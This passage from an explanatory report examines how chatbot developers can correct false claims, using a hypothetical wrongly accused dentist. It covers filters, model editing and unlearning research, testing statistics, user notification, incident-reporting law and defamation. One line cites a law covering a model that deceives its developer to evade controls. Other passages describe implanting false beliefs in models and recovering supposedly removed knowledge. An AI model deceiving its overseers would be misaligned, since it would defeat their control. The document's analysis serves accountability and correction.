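David Mayer, a theatre historian in Manchester, had payments frozen and travel disrupted in his last years because a Chechen rebel on a terrorist watch list had used the same name. Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*, a reprint of a New York Times story, says OpenAI wouldn't discuss whether ChatGPT's block on the name was related to him. Either way, a filter that matches only a name confuses people who share it, as the watch list did.

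The block was also a poor correction. Someone who had read that Hood took bribes and came back to check would get an error message, which might make the accusation seem more plausible. The block also kept ChatGPT from telling anyone that Hood had exposed the bribery. And the filter didn't cover OpenAI's API, so other companies' chatbots could still have repeated the claim. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 855* records the filter itself as an incident.

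Techdirt argues that blocking names may be the cheapest way to avoid legal threats but isn't sustainable. Blocking a name for a few days seems reasonable as an emergency measure, because an error message about Hood is better than a false claim that he is a criminal. OpenAI's mistake was to leave the blocks in place for so long without telling the people concerned.

For Velling, the developer could use a narrower filter that blocks only answers linking her name to fraud or a lost licence, leaving her address and opening hours available. But a narrow filter is more likely to miss a false claim when the wording changes. If it looks for "revoked", it will miss "she is no longer allowed to practise".

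### Changing what the model reads

If the accusation came from a web page, the developer can stop the chatbot from retrieving that page. This is quick, but other pages may repeat the claim. News stories about Google's glue advice, for example, became a source for more of the same advice. The developer also has to check whether the page is wrong before excluding it, because a dentist who did lose a licence has an incentive to report the board's accurate notice as false.

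A line in the system prompt can correct errors that have no source page. The developer could write "Nora Velling's licence is valid", but adding a line for every wrongly accused person would soon make the prompt unmanageable. A general instruction is more practical, such as to report disciplinary action only when an official record matches the person's full name and town.

Models don't always stick to the information in their prompts. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared ways of getting a model to adopt new facts, such as the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F. For the prompting method, they used the most effective of 20 persuasive system prompts written by another AI model. The prompted model applied the false temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven, but it often abandoned such facts when a second model argued against them over four turns. Those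 facts were false, so a true statement about an obscure dentist like Velling should be easier to maintain. Still, a patient who insists that Velling is a fraud puts similar pressure on the chatbot.

Another option is to check each answer before the user sees it. Software splits the answer into separate claims, looks for a passage in the retrieved pages that supports each one, and removes any claim without support. This would catch an accusation the model had invented. It would catch the confusion with Nora Vellinger, the near-namesake who did lose her licence, only if it compares names and towns carefully. The check also makes every answer cost more and take longer.

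Checking an answer against its source won't catch an error in the source or an important omission from the answer. Google had clinicians review the health answers that the Guardian had criticised, and iAfrica reports that the clinicians found many of the answers accurate and supported by their sources. But a summary of liver tests can have every number copied correctly and still mislead patients if it doesn't account for their age and sex.

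### Editing and removing facts

If the model learned the accusation in training, the developer may want to change the model itself. A model stores what it has learned in billions of numbers called weights, and model editing changes some of them so that the model gives a different answer about one fact. In early work, researchers commonly reported success rates of around 96%.

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested six editing methods on questions that a model had got wrong. On average, only 38.5% of the edits led to a correct answer. Earlier tests of such methods had been too easy, mainly because they fed the model parts of the right answer. For example, one question asks whom the photographer Grete Stern married. The answer is Horacio Coppola, and under the old procedure a model that began with the wrong first name would still be given "Horacio" before it had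 to produce "Coppola". The old tests also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, which hid any mistakes that followed.

The 38.5% average is low partly because two of the methods did very badly. They often gave the right answer and then added false statements, as if a chatbot wrote that Velling's licence is valid and then described how she lost it. The other four methods averaged 52%. Rewording the question lowered success further. On the newest model, Llama-3-8b, the best result fell from 69% to 57% when the question was paraphrased. These results came from single edits, each made to a fresh copy of the model. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits to the same model, average success fell to about 10%.

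A method called AlphaEdit tries to prevent this build-up of damage. It treats part of the model as a lookup table. A list of numbers k, which represents a subject such as Velling, goes in, and Wk, which carries information about her, comes out. W is the table of weights. AlphaEdit multiplies its change Δ by a matrix P, chosen so that Pk₀ = 0 for a sample of subjects k₀ that should stay the same. For those subjects,

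(W + ΔP)k₀ = Wk₀

so the edit has no effect on them at that point in the model. The guarantee doesn't extend to facts outside the sample.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, ran a longer test of the method. After 2,000 edits to Llama3-8B, the model preferred the new answer to the old one 99% of the time, and 93% when they reworded the question. However, its score on closely related facts that should have stayed the same fell from 89% to 69%. After 5,000 edits, it preferred the new answer only 49% of the time, no better than chance. The method also largely failed on two other model families, Phi-3 and Gemma-2. Even the 99% figure does not mean the model would give the new answer that often, because it can prefer the new answer to the old one and still write something else.

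Edits made in English may not work in other languages. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, used AlphaEdit to edit facts in Llama-3.1-8B in English, then tested the model in five languages. The model preferred the new answer 97% of the time in English and 90% in German, but only 59% in Hindi, 58% in Chinese and 54% in Urdu. AlphaEdit calculates its change from the model's internal representation of the English question. The representation of the German question is fairly similar, but those of the Hindi and Urdu questions are so different that little of the change carries over.

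Removing a fact, which researchers call unlearning, has similar problems. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to remove 25 facts about the Challenger space shuttle disaster from a small Llama model. They asked about each fact in many wordings and counted it as forgotten only if none of the answers revealed it. After they used a method called RMU, the model still revealed one of the 25 facts in response to direct questions, such as how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart. It revealed 20 when they added indirect questions, which mentioned "the disaster of January 1986" instead of naming the shuttle. It revealed all 25 when they reversed the question and asked, for example, which shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds.

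Removal also damaged related knowledge. Before removal, the model could answer 44% of questions about the shuttle that didn't concern the disaster, such as when it first flew. Four of the six methods reduced that to zero. Some methods also replaced the missing fact with gibberish or new falsehoods. For example, after the researchers removed facts about a famous singer's personal troubles, one model answered a question about them with invented abuse allegations. A developer that tried to remove the accusation against Velling could therefore cause the model to make a worse one.

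Better training examples helped a lot. When Peleg and colleagues used a more varied set of questions and their own method, the model produced none of the 25 facts, and its score on knowledge it should have kept fell only from 51.1% to 50.5%. This suggests that careful removal is possible, at least for one topic in a small model.

Other experiments show why the developer shouldn't test only the original question. In one example from *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026), a reworded question brought back a supposedly forgotten name under four common methods. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) warns that removed knowledge can also come back through related facts. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) reports that removing knowledge in one language has little effect in most others, though the removal partly carries over between similar languages such as English and French.

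In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) found somewhat better transfer across languages with a different method. Removal in English also passed their test in Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters. It failed in Hindi written in its own script, so the script can affect whether removal transfers.

All these experiments used open models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and most implanted false facts or removed true ones. Replacing a false claim with the truth may be easier, because the truth is more likely to fit the rest of the model's knowledge. But a good answer to the original question is not enough to show that an edit has worked.

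### Retraining or withdrawing

Retraining can correct a model more thoroughly than targeted edits can. Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 documents for each new fact, including imitation news articles and textbooks, and trained a model on them together with 40,000 ordinary web texts. The new facts usually influenced related tasks and held up when challenged, unless they contradicted basic knowledge such as the law of gravity. Targeted edits with AlphaEdit did poorly on both measures.

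Writing 40,000 documents for every wrongly accused person would be impractical. Without the ordinary web texts and a special tag on the documents, the model also tended to bring up the new fact in unrelated conversations, which Velling would hate. For errors about little-known people, training the model to decline when it doesn't know is a better use of effort. It could help thousands of people at once, although the model would probably also decline some questions it could have answered correctly.

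Withdrawal is the most drastic remedy, though it takes only hours. It makes sense when a feature makes serious errors faster than the developer can correct them, or when nobody knows the cause. The developer has to withdraw the model everywhere it might make the claim, which Google didn't do when it removed Gemma from one website but left it available to developers. Google also stopped showing AI Overviews for the liver searches but still offered to run those searches in AI Mode, its separate chatbot-style search.

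### Testing the correction

The developer should write its test questions before it makes the change. If engineers choose them afterwards, they will be tempted to choose questions that the new version answers well. A test set for Velling could look like this:

| Questions | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|
| The patient's original question | Any accusation against Velling |
| Rewordings, including "Why did Velling lose her licence?" | The answer accepts or repeats the accusation |
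| "Which dentists in this town have lost their licences?" | Velling is on the list |
| The same questions in other languages that patients use | Any accusation |
| Questions about other dentists with disgraced near-namesakes | The answer confuses the two people |
| Questions about dentists who really did lose their licences | The answer leaves this out |
| Velling's address and opening hours | A wrong answer or a refusal |

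The last two rows check for new errors. A chatbot that never mentions disciplinary action would pass every other row, but a patient could then book an appointment with Vellinger without learning about the disciplinary action.

Lizzo and Heck propose three levels of testing for removed information: the original questions, the same content in other forms, and deliberate attempts to recover it. They designed these tests for privacy, where one leak can be enough to do damage. For a false accusation, the second level probably matters most, since most of the harm arises when patients ask ordinary questions. Lizzo and Heck acknowledge that even passing all three levels doesn't prove the information is gone.

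Engineers should test the old and new versions on the same day with the same questions. Otherwise they may credit their change with an improvement that had another cause, such as an edited web page. The developer can then publish both rates, for example 20 accusations in 1,000 answers from the old version and none in 1,000 from the new one, along with the change in refusals.

A correction can also stop working later. Search results change, a new system prompt may conflict with the old instruction, and an edit to one model's weights doesn't carry over to a replacement trained from scratch. The developer should therefore add the questions about Velling to the tests that every new version has to pass. It could also rerun those questions after a week and then every month.

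Outside testers are useful because they think of questions that the developer didn't. For the liver searches, the Guardian tried wordings that Google had missed, and TechBriefly says TechCrunch, a technology news site, later found that those summaries had gone too. That check covered only a few searches, but it is more than Google published. A better arrangement would give an independent tester access to both versions and let Velling suggest some of the questions. The tester should keep some questions private so that the developer can't simply block them.

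Members of the public can't reliably check on their own whether a correction works. When fake screenshots of AI Overviews circulated in 2024, Google encouraged people to run the searches themselves. But getting a normal answer doesn't prove that a screenshot is fake, because answers may vary or Google may already have blocked the one in the screenshot.

### What zero errors can show

Suppose the corrected chatbot makes no accusation in 300 tests. If the old rate was 2% and nothing had changed, the chance of this would be 0.98^300, or about 0.2%. So the correction, or something else that happened at the same time, almost certainly reduced the rate.

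That doesn't mean that the rate is now zero. The 3/n limit for failed attempts to reproduce an error applies here too. It comes from setting (1 − p)^n, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent tests, to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the solution is approximately p = −ln(0.05)/n. Since −ln(0.05) is about 3, the upper limit is 3/n, or 1% for 300 tests. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that an operation is safe because none of their patients has had a complication. A University of York note uses a threshold of 2.5% instead of 5%, which raises the limit for 300 tests to about 1.2%.

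If the 300 tests were a random sample of all questions about dentists, and the product received a million such questions, up to 10,000 answers could be false. To lower that limit to one false answer in 10,000, the developer would need 30,000 tests without an error. Even then, up to 100 of a million answers could be false.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, and tests of nearly identical prompts aren't. Suppose engineers write ten questions about Velling and run each one 30 times, which gives them 300 answers but covers only ten wordings. If the chatbot fails on "Has Velling ever been in trouble?" and that question isn't among the ten, repeating them will never reveal the failure.

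Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size:

effective n = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here m is the number of runs per wording, and r measures how similar the results are within a wording, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 300 answers, 30 runs per wording and r = 0.5, the effective size is 300 ÷ 15.5, or about 19. The upper limit is then roughly 15% rather than 1%. The engineers can't estimate r from a test with no errors, but they can from the old version's results.

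Besides using similar questions, engineers can go wrong by running all 300 tests in one afternoon. The chatbot may retrieve the same few pages each time, and a new page about Vellinger could change all the answers the next day. It is better to use 300 different questions, preferably based on what people really ask, and spread them over several weeks. Repeating one question is still useful for measuring how often the chatbot gets it wrong.

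### Reaching people who believed the error

Correcting a chatbot's later answers doesn't help a patient who has already cancelled an appointment because of a false one. Newspaper readers all see the same article, so the editor can attach a correction to it and print another in the next issue. Some readers will miss the correction, but anyone can look it up. A chatbot may give ten patients differently worded accusations in private conversations, so there is no shared page to correct. There is also nobody obvious to complain to. In IBTimes UK's *'ChatGPT Falsely Accused Me Of Sexually Harassing A Student'*, Turley contrasts this with a newspaper story, where the person it defames can contact the reporter.

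In one respect, though, chatbots could do better than newspapers. A newspaper doesn't know who read a particular article, while a developer with logs may know exactly which accounts received the accusation. It could search for answers that mention Velling, have staff confirm which ones contain the false claim, and post a correction in those conversations. It might read:

"On March 3, this chatbot stated that the dentist Nora Velling had lost her licence for fraud. That was false. She has a valid licence, and no one has accused her of fraud. If you shared the claim, please share this correction too."

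The developer should send this only to people who saw the accusation. Otherwise, someone who only asked for Velling's opening hours would learn of the accusation for the first time. Any email alert should leave out Velling's name, since other people may share the patient's inbox.

The developer won't be able to reach some readers, because they weren't logged in or because it has deleted the logs. Others will have used a deployer's product, such as a health insurer's chatbot. The developer may not know who they are, so it has to tell the insurer, which can contact its customers.

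Google could show a correction to an AI Overview above the results for the same search, since many people see these summaries without starting a conversation. After the Kirk shooting, a short notice that an earlier summary had wrongly identified Hunter Kozak as a suspect would have reached at least the people who searched for Kozak again. As with a postmortem, the person concerned should have a say in the correction. Any public correction should begin with the correct fact, such as "Nora Velling has a valid licence", so that a system that retrieves only the first line gets it right.

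Notifying everyone who saw a trivial error would be impractical, and people would soon ignore the messages. The effort is easier to justify when the error is a false accusation of a crime or dangerous medical advice. If only ten people read the false claim that Velling was a fraud, the developer needs to send ten messages.

The company should give Velling a private account of what went wrong and a short statement, signed by a named person there, that the accusation was false. She could show the statement to patients, her insurer or the dental board, who have no other way to check what the chatbot told people. Whether a corrected answer satisfies a court, or the right to rectification in European data protection law, is a separate question.

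## Reporting errors to regulators and incident databases

Developers don't have to report most factual errors to a government. The reporting laws in Europe, California and New York mainly concern deaths, serious injuries and disasters, and a statement that misleads people or damages a reputation rarely meets their definitions of a reportable incident.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act contains two separate duties to report a "serious incident". Sidhu and colleagues quote the definition, which covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

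- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

*Article 73* of the EU AI Act places a reporting duty on "providers" of high-risk systems. The Act uses "provider" to mean a developer, including a company that has a system built for it and sells it under its own name. High-risk systems include AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring and credit scoring.

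A provider has to report as soon as it finds that its system caused the incident or probably did, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone died, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", meaning a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states at once. The first report can be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. A company that doesn't report can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025).

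Under the EU AI Act, a developer must inform the authorities before it investigates an incident in a way that alters the system and could distort a later analysis of the causes. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) cites two examples of such changes from the European Commission's draft guidance: replacing the components involved and modifying log files. A well-meaning developer could easily break this rule while hurrying to fix a dangerous answer. The safest course is to save a copy of the system and send a short first report before changing anything.

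Article 73 took effect on 2 August 2026, but it probably doesn't apply to any systems yet. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the EU's rules on high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for sensitive purposes and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 wasn't postponed, but the rules that decide which systems count as high-risk were, so it is hard to see who could owe a report before December 2027. Even then, a system that was already on the market will be exempt until its design changes significantly. National enforcement may also be slow to start, because member states first have to set up the authorities responsible for it, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) points out.

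The other duty, which the postponement doesn't affect, comes from Article 55. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, whatever people use them for. Their developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can comply. Ezell and colleagues note that its third draft called for a "root cause analysis" without explaining how to conduct one. The final code of July 2025 kept the requirement. Signatories must describe the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, so a general statement that AI can make mistakes wouldn't be enough.

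The July regulation also gives the AI Office more power over many of the products discussed here. With some exceptions, it now supervises any system whose developer also made the underlying model, as well as AI built into very large platforms and search engines. That should include ChatGPT, Grok and Google's AI Overviews. The office can order a company to keep data and explain its system. If a company under investigation promises a change, the office can make the promise binding and impose daily penalties for breaking it. Nobody had that power over the promises that OpenAI and xAI made in their public accounts in 2025. But the office can use this power only to enforce the AI Act, which contains no general duty to be accurate.

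### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", the companies that train the largest models. They have to report a "critical safety incident", which Sidhu and colleagues quote as any of four events:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and a person is killed or injured as a result.
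- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this kills or injures someone.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and so makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

Under the law, a catastrophic risk is roughly a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of certain ways, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack largely by itself.

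The developer has 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The 24-hour limit applies only to incidents that already meet the definition, so it doesn't apply when a chatbot recommends a lethal dose to one person.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The legislature then rewrote it to follow California's law more closely (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The act now defines a critical safety incident as California's law does, but gives developers only 72 hours to report one (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for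 Frontier AI Models*). The rewrite also cut the maximum penalties by nine tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

According to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, a New York incident report will have to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. IRMI's list doesn't include the cause, the number of people affected or the correction. Members of the public will also be able to report incidents, but only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

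### Three errors put to the test

Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a patient that two medicines are safe to take together, and the patient ends up in hospital. This is the strongest case for a report, because the Commission's draft guidance counts hospitalisation as serious harm and doesn't require the AI to be the direct cause. One of its examples is an incorrect medical analysis that does harm only after a doctor acts on it. The guidance was written for Article 73, but Latham & Watkins suggest that companies can also use it as a reference point for Article 55. The developer of a highly capable model should therefore probably report the injury to the AI Office.

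The deadline starts when the developer becomes aware of the incident, but the developer might never find out, because a hospital has little reason to write to a chatbot company. If a pharmacy had put the chatbot on its website, the pharmacy might know. Under the draft guidance, the deployer of a high-risk system must tell the provider within 24 hours, but an ordinary chatbot isn't high-risk, so the pharmacy wouldn't have to tell the developer. A company that sells its chatbot as a medical device would report the injury under the EU's device laws, and Article 73 would cover only breaches of fundamental rights.

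The same injury isn't reportable in California or New York, where the thresholds are higher. In May 2025, a California teenager died of an overdose after reportedly asking ChatGPT for guidance on drug use, one of the cases in Atherton's roundup. The guidance may have been dangerous without being false. But even if a false answer clearly caused such a death today, SB 53 probably wouldn't require a report, because the case would involve neither a catastrophe nor, on any ordinary reading, a loss of control. In Europe, the developer would have to report it within 10 days.

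Wrong voting dates are harder to classify. If a chatbot gives thousands of people the wrong registration deadline, some will lose the chance to vote, and voting is a fundamental right. But the European definition requires a breach of an obligation under EU law, and it isn't obvious which obligation a developer breaches when its chatbot gets a date wrong. The AI Act treats systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, but a general chatbot that answers a question about a deadline isn't intended for that. The two US laws don't cover the error, however many voters it misleads.

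The false claim about Nora Velling, the imaginary dentist, could matter under EU law if she practised in Europe. Data protection law requires personal data to be accurate, and it exists partly to protect fundamental rights. However, the draft guidance limits reports to serious violations that affect many people, and it rules out one-off cases. The claim may not qualify because it was about only one dentist, even though ten patients read it.

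The developer might have something to report if it found that its chatbot was confusing thousands of professionals with disgraced people who have similar names. This creates a bad incentive to treat Velling's complaint as an isolated mistake, which leaves nothing to report, instead of looking for a pattern.

| | Accusation against Velling | Wrong voting dates | Wrong medical advice, then hospital |
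|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | No | No | Only if the product is high-risk, and device rules may apply instead |
| EU, most capable models | Probably not, unless many people are affected | Unclear | Probably, by the model's developer |
| California | No | No | No |
| New York, from 2027 | No | No | No |

Most of the well-known errors would fall outside these rules too. Bard's error about a telescope, the advice to put glue on pizza, Apple's false headlines and Gemma's invented accusation caused no physical injuries. Google's liver test summaries came closest, although the Guardian found that they were dangerous without identifying a patient they had injured. The false accusations after the Kirk shooting might have led to an attack on someone, but they would probably have become reportable in Europe only if that had happened.

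The high thresholds in the American laws are defensible because the laws are meant to warn governments of disasters. But they leave regulators without routine reports of the errors that people encounter most.

### What the voluntary databases record

Outside these laws, the public record depends mostly on journalists and volunteers. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone. Sidhu and colleagues quote its definition of an incident, "an alleged harm or near harm event", which would easily include the claim about Velling. The OECD's monitor collects reports of harm from reputable news outlets. In practice, an error usually needs press coverage to appear in either, and a false claim about a dentist that only ten patients read won't get that coverage.

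Atherton counted 109 incidents added between February and April 2026. The largest group, with 22 entries, was scams that used fake videos or voices. Ten entries concerned the credibility of court filings, journalism and official documents. A South African draft policy on AI cited sources that apparently didn't exist, and the news site Ars Technica retracted an article that presented AI-generated text as direct quotations. In cases like these, the institution that published the error had often used the AI tool itself. Atherton's discussion of them doesn't name the models, so readers can't tell from it which developers to question.

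The number of entries is also a poor guide to how often errors happen. Atherton had been searching Balkan news sources for cases that the database had missed, and many of the new entries describe events from 2024 or earlier. A rise in entries from Croatia therefore reflects where an editor was looking. The database has no figures for how much people use each product, so a chatbot with ten entries and a billion users may be much safer than one with two entries and ten thousand users.

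Incidents are hard to count even when the facts are clear. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a failure that recurs should count as one incident or many, and nobody has settled the question. A false claim that an AI Overview shows to a million people may get one entry in the database, the same as a mistake that one person saw. The database has several schemes for classifying incidents by harm or cause, but its editors haven't applied any of them to every entry.

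### A study of 480 incidents

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) used the database to test whether companies follow the rules after an AI failure. The study started with 1,365 records and kept 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026. Software searched the press reports and other data on each incident for signs that a company had met each of nine requirements. These came from the AI Act, the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) and a voluntary framework from NIST, a US standards agency. For example, words such as "recall" or "shutdown" counted as evidence that a company had withdrawn a system.

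In 77.1% of incidents, there was no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires once a product is on the market. Among the incidents serious enough for Article 73, 82.9% showed no evidence of a report to the authorities. Companies withdrew systems in some form in 57.5% of incidents, though usually after outside pressure. In 92.2% of the 219 incidents covered by the GDPR, there was too little evidence to reach a conclusion under that law.

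Mumtaz and colleagues call the missing evidence "non-compliance" but acknowledge it isn't a legal finding. The label is especially misleading for Article 73. The study came out in May 2026, about three months before Article 73 took effect, so none of the companies had a duty to report under it. And if a company had told a regulator privately, a newspaper story might not have mentioned it.

Companies' own monitoring detected only 24 of the study's 480 incidents. Of those 24, 87.5% showed full or partial compliance with the AI Act's monitoring rule, compared with 5.3% of the incidents that outsiders found. The researchers suggest that internal monitoring may improve compliance, but warn that well-run companies may simply be more likely to have it. They also used the way an incident was detected as evidence of whether the company had monitoring, so an incident caught by a company's own monitoring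 was likely to count as compliant almost by definition. The gap is therefore weak evidence that monitoring improves compliance.

The finding that outsiders detected 95% of the incidents is useful mainly as a description of the database. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, which used Microsoft's internal records, found that automated monitors caught most of the incidents in those records. Companies presumably fix many problems that never reach the press, so the public record is heavily weighted towards failures that companies missed, or at least didn't announce.

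The study offers only indirect evidence about factual errors, because the researchers removed cases of pure misinformation. A similar study of false statements would have to look for different things, such as whether the company corrected the claim and told the people who had read it.

### What a better report would contain

Several groups have proposed standard reports that would make incidents easier to compare. The OECD published a common framework with 29 criteria in 2025. The European Commission wants its rules to align with the OECD's work, according to its notice about the draft guidance, *AI Act* (2025).

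According to Sidhu and colleagues, the OECD's framework emphasizes how people were using the system, how much it could do by itself, and whether several systems were involved. It separates direct causes from contributing factors and has categories such as human error, deliberate misuse and overreliance on AI. Reporters can add details about failures in the data, the model or the wider system.

In another proposal, Dixon and Frase of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University want reports to cover the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, the people and organisations affected, the surrounding circumstances, and technical data, including the developer's published documentation of the model and its training data. In an earlier paper, they argued for a hybrid scheme that combines mandatory reports from companies with voluntary ones and reports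 from the public. Under that scheme, Velling could report the accusation herself, even if the developer had decided it was too minor to report.

Sidhu and colleagues propose a reporting form and guidelines for the monitoring that must come before a report. A developer would set a target for how quickly it detects incidents, with consequences for missing it, such as an outside audit. It would follow news stories and research about its products as well as its own alarms. It would check the sensitivity of those alarms regularly, perhaps monthly, and after every model update. Staff could filter out repetitive alerts, but not severe ones or new kinds of problem. For each incident, they would record how many people it affected, how often it happened, how long it lasted and how serious it was.

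The form has initial, follow-up and final versions, linked by an ID number. The reporter marks each date or figure as known, estimated or unknown. Velling's developer might enter ten affected users as an estimate, because it had already deleted some logs, and one affected non-user as known. It would describe the false statement and explain the cause separately. It could tick "reputational harm" and, if its software had cut short the page that cleared her, "system issue".

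| | What it asks about cause | What it asks about reach and harm |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | What went wrong and the likely cause, with the root cause in the final report | Mainly the effect on users |
| OECD | Direct cause or contributing factor, with detailed categories | Many groups, including children, businesses and trade unions |
| CSET | Detailed causal categories and technical documents | Severity, frequency, whether the harm can be remedied |
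| Sidhu and colleagues | Suspected factors, technical and organisational | Users and non-users separately, financial loss, type of harm |

The Commission's focus on users is a serious weakness in cases of false accusation, because it could leave out people like Velling. Sidhu and colleagues propose a form that handles these cases much better.

Their comparison of the frameworks gives less attention to repair than to cause. The Commission asks for the date when an incident ended but doesn't define that date. It could mean the day engineers fixed the chatbot or the day the harm stopped, which for Velling might be months later. The form from Sidhu and colleagues avoids this ambiguity by using the date when the system returned to normal. That date is easier to establish, but a developer could report the incident as over while patients were still avoiding Velling's practice. A better form would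 include both dates, the error rates before and after the correction, and how many of the people who saw the claim had received a correction.

Requiring more detail could also make reports less reliable, because a company with two days to report can't complete a root cause analysis and a long form could encourage it to guess. The Commission asks for a likely cause first and a definite one later, which seems sensible as long as somebody insists on the final report.

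### Near misses and minor errors

Dixon and Frase would make companies report every incident, however minor, and near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but didn't. In one entry in Atherton's roundup, a reportedly AI-generated warning of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, led to an order for extra fluids for a dialysis patient. The fluids may have been unsafe for the patient, and a clinician stepped in. Article 73 wouldn't require a report, since nobody was seriously hurt. But the next clinician might be less alert, and a regulator that had seen 20 similar reports could warn hospitals before anyone died.

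Minor errors can matter when they are repeated. The same wrong voting date given in thousands of conversations could affect a close election. Sidhu and colleagues cite the argument that harms like this become visible only when someone puts the reports together. They also note that industries with mature safety systems routinely collect reports of near misses, while AI has no widely used equivalent.

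The main objection is the volume of reports. A cautious estimate earlier in this report put the number of false answers in Google's AI Overviews at more than five million a day. If only one in 10,000 counted as a near miss, Google would have to file about 500 reports a day for that one feature. NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation has received an average of roughly 110 a day since 1976. A regulator that had to read hundreds of reports a day about minor errors, such as wrong museum dates, might overlook a serious one, such as a wrong drug dose.

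Near misses are much harder to recognise in chatbot conversations than in aviation. Radar shows when two planes almost collide, but when a chatbot tells a patient the wrong dose and the patient ignores it, the developer usually can't tell that anything dangerous happened.

SB 53 already requires developers to report when a model deceives them in a way that increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt. Requiring reports of every factual error would be unworkable, but a narrower rule could provide most of the benefit. Developers could report individual near misses when they find false medical advice that could kill or a recurring false accusation of a serious crime. Regular error rates from sample tests would be enough to show the regulator patterns in other errors.

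### Consumer protection law

A government can investigate an error without waiting for the company to report it. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices in almost any industry, including AI. Broadly, a practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

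In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic has said the investigation could be costly and force changes to the design of its models.

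The reported focus is on safety incidents, so it isn't clear whether the FTC will look at ordinary factual errors. But its powers could cover some of them, without anyone having to prove that 50 people had been injured. If a developer announced that it had corrected the claim about Velling while its own tests still showed the accusation in 2% of answers, the announcement could be deceptive. An advertisement that called a chatbot reliable on medical questions might also be deceptive if the company's internal error rates showed otherwise.

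A company that promises very little is harder to accuse of deception, so the law may encourage vague statements and prominent disclaimers. The unfairness rule could still apply, but the FTC would have to show substantial harm to consumers, and Velling isn't a consumer of the chatbot that accused her. An investigation can also take years, and the public may learn little from it unless it ends in a lawsuit or a settlement. If Velling wants compensation, she will probably have to sue.

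## Defamation suits in the United States

In the United States, Velling would sue for defamation, which covers false statements that damage someone's reputation. American courts have little experience applying it to AI. Nine such suits had been filed by June 2026, according to *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog where law professor Eugene Volokh follows the cases. OpenAI won one after both sides had gathered their evidence, Meta settled another, and Google has failed to get two dismissed completely. As of October 2025, no US court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot, according to *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*.

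### What Velling would have to prove

The rules vary by state, but she would broadly need four things:

- A false statement of fact about her that would damage her reputation. "The board revoked Velling's licence for fraud" is one. "Velling charges too much" is an opinion.
- Publication, which here only means that the statement reached someone other than Velling. One patient is enough. If she typed in her own name and nobody else saw the answer, there was no publication.
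- Fault on the developer's part.
- Harm. Some states presume it when the statement accuses someone of a crime or of professional misconduct. Tennessee doesn't, but its courts accept humiliation or emotional distress as well as lost income.

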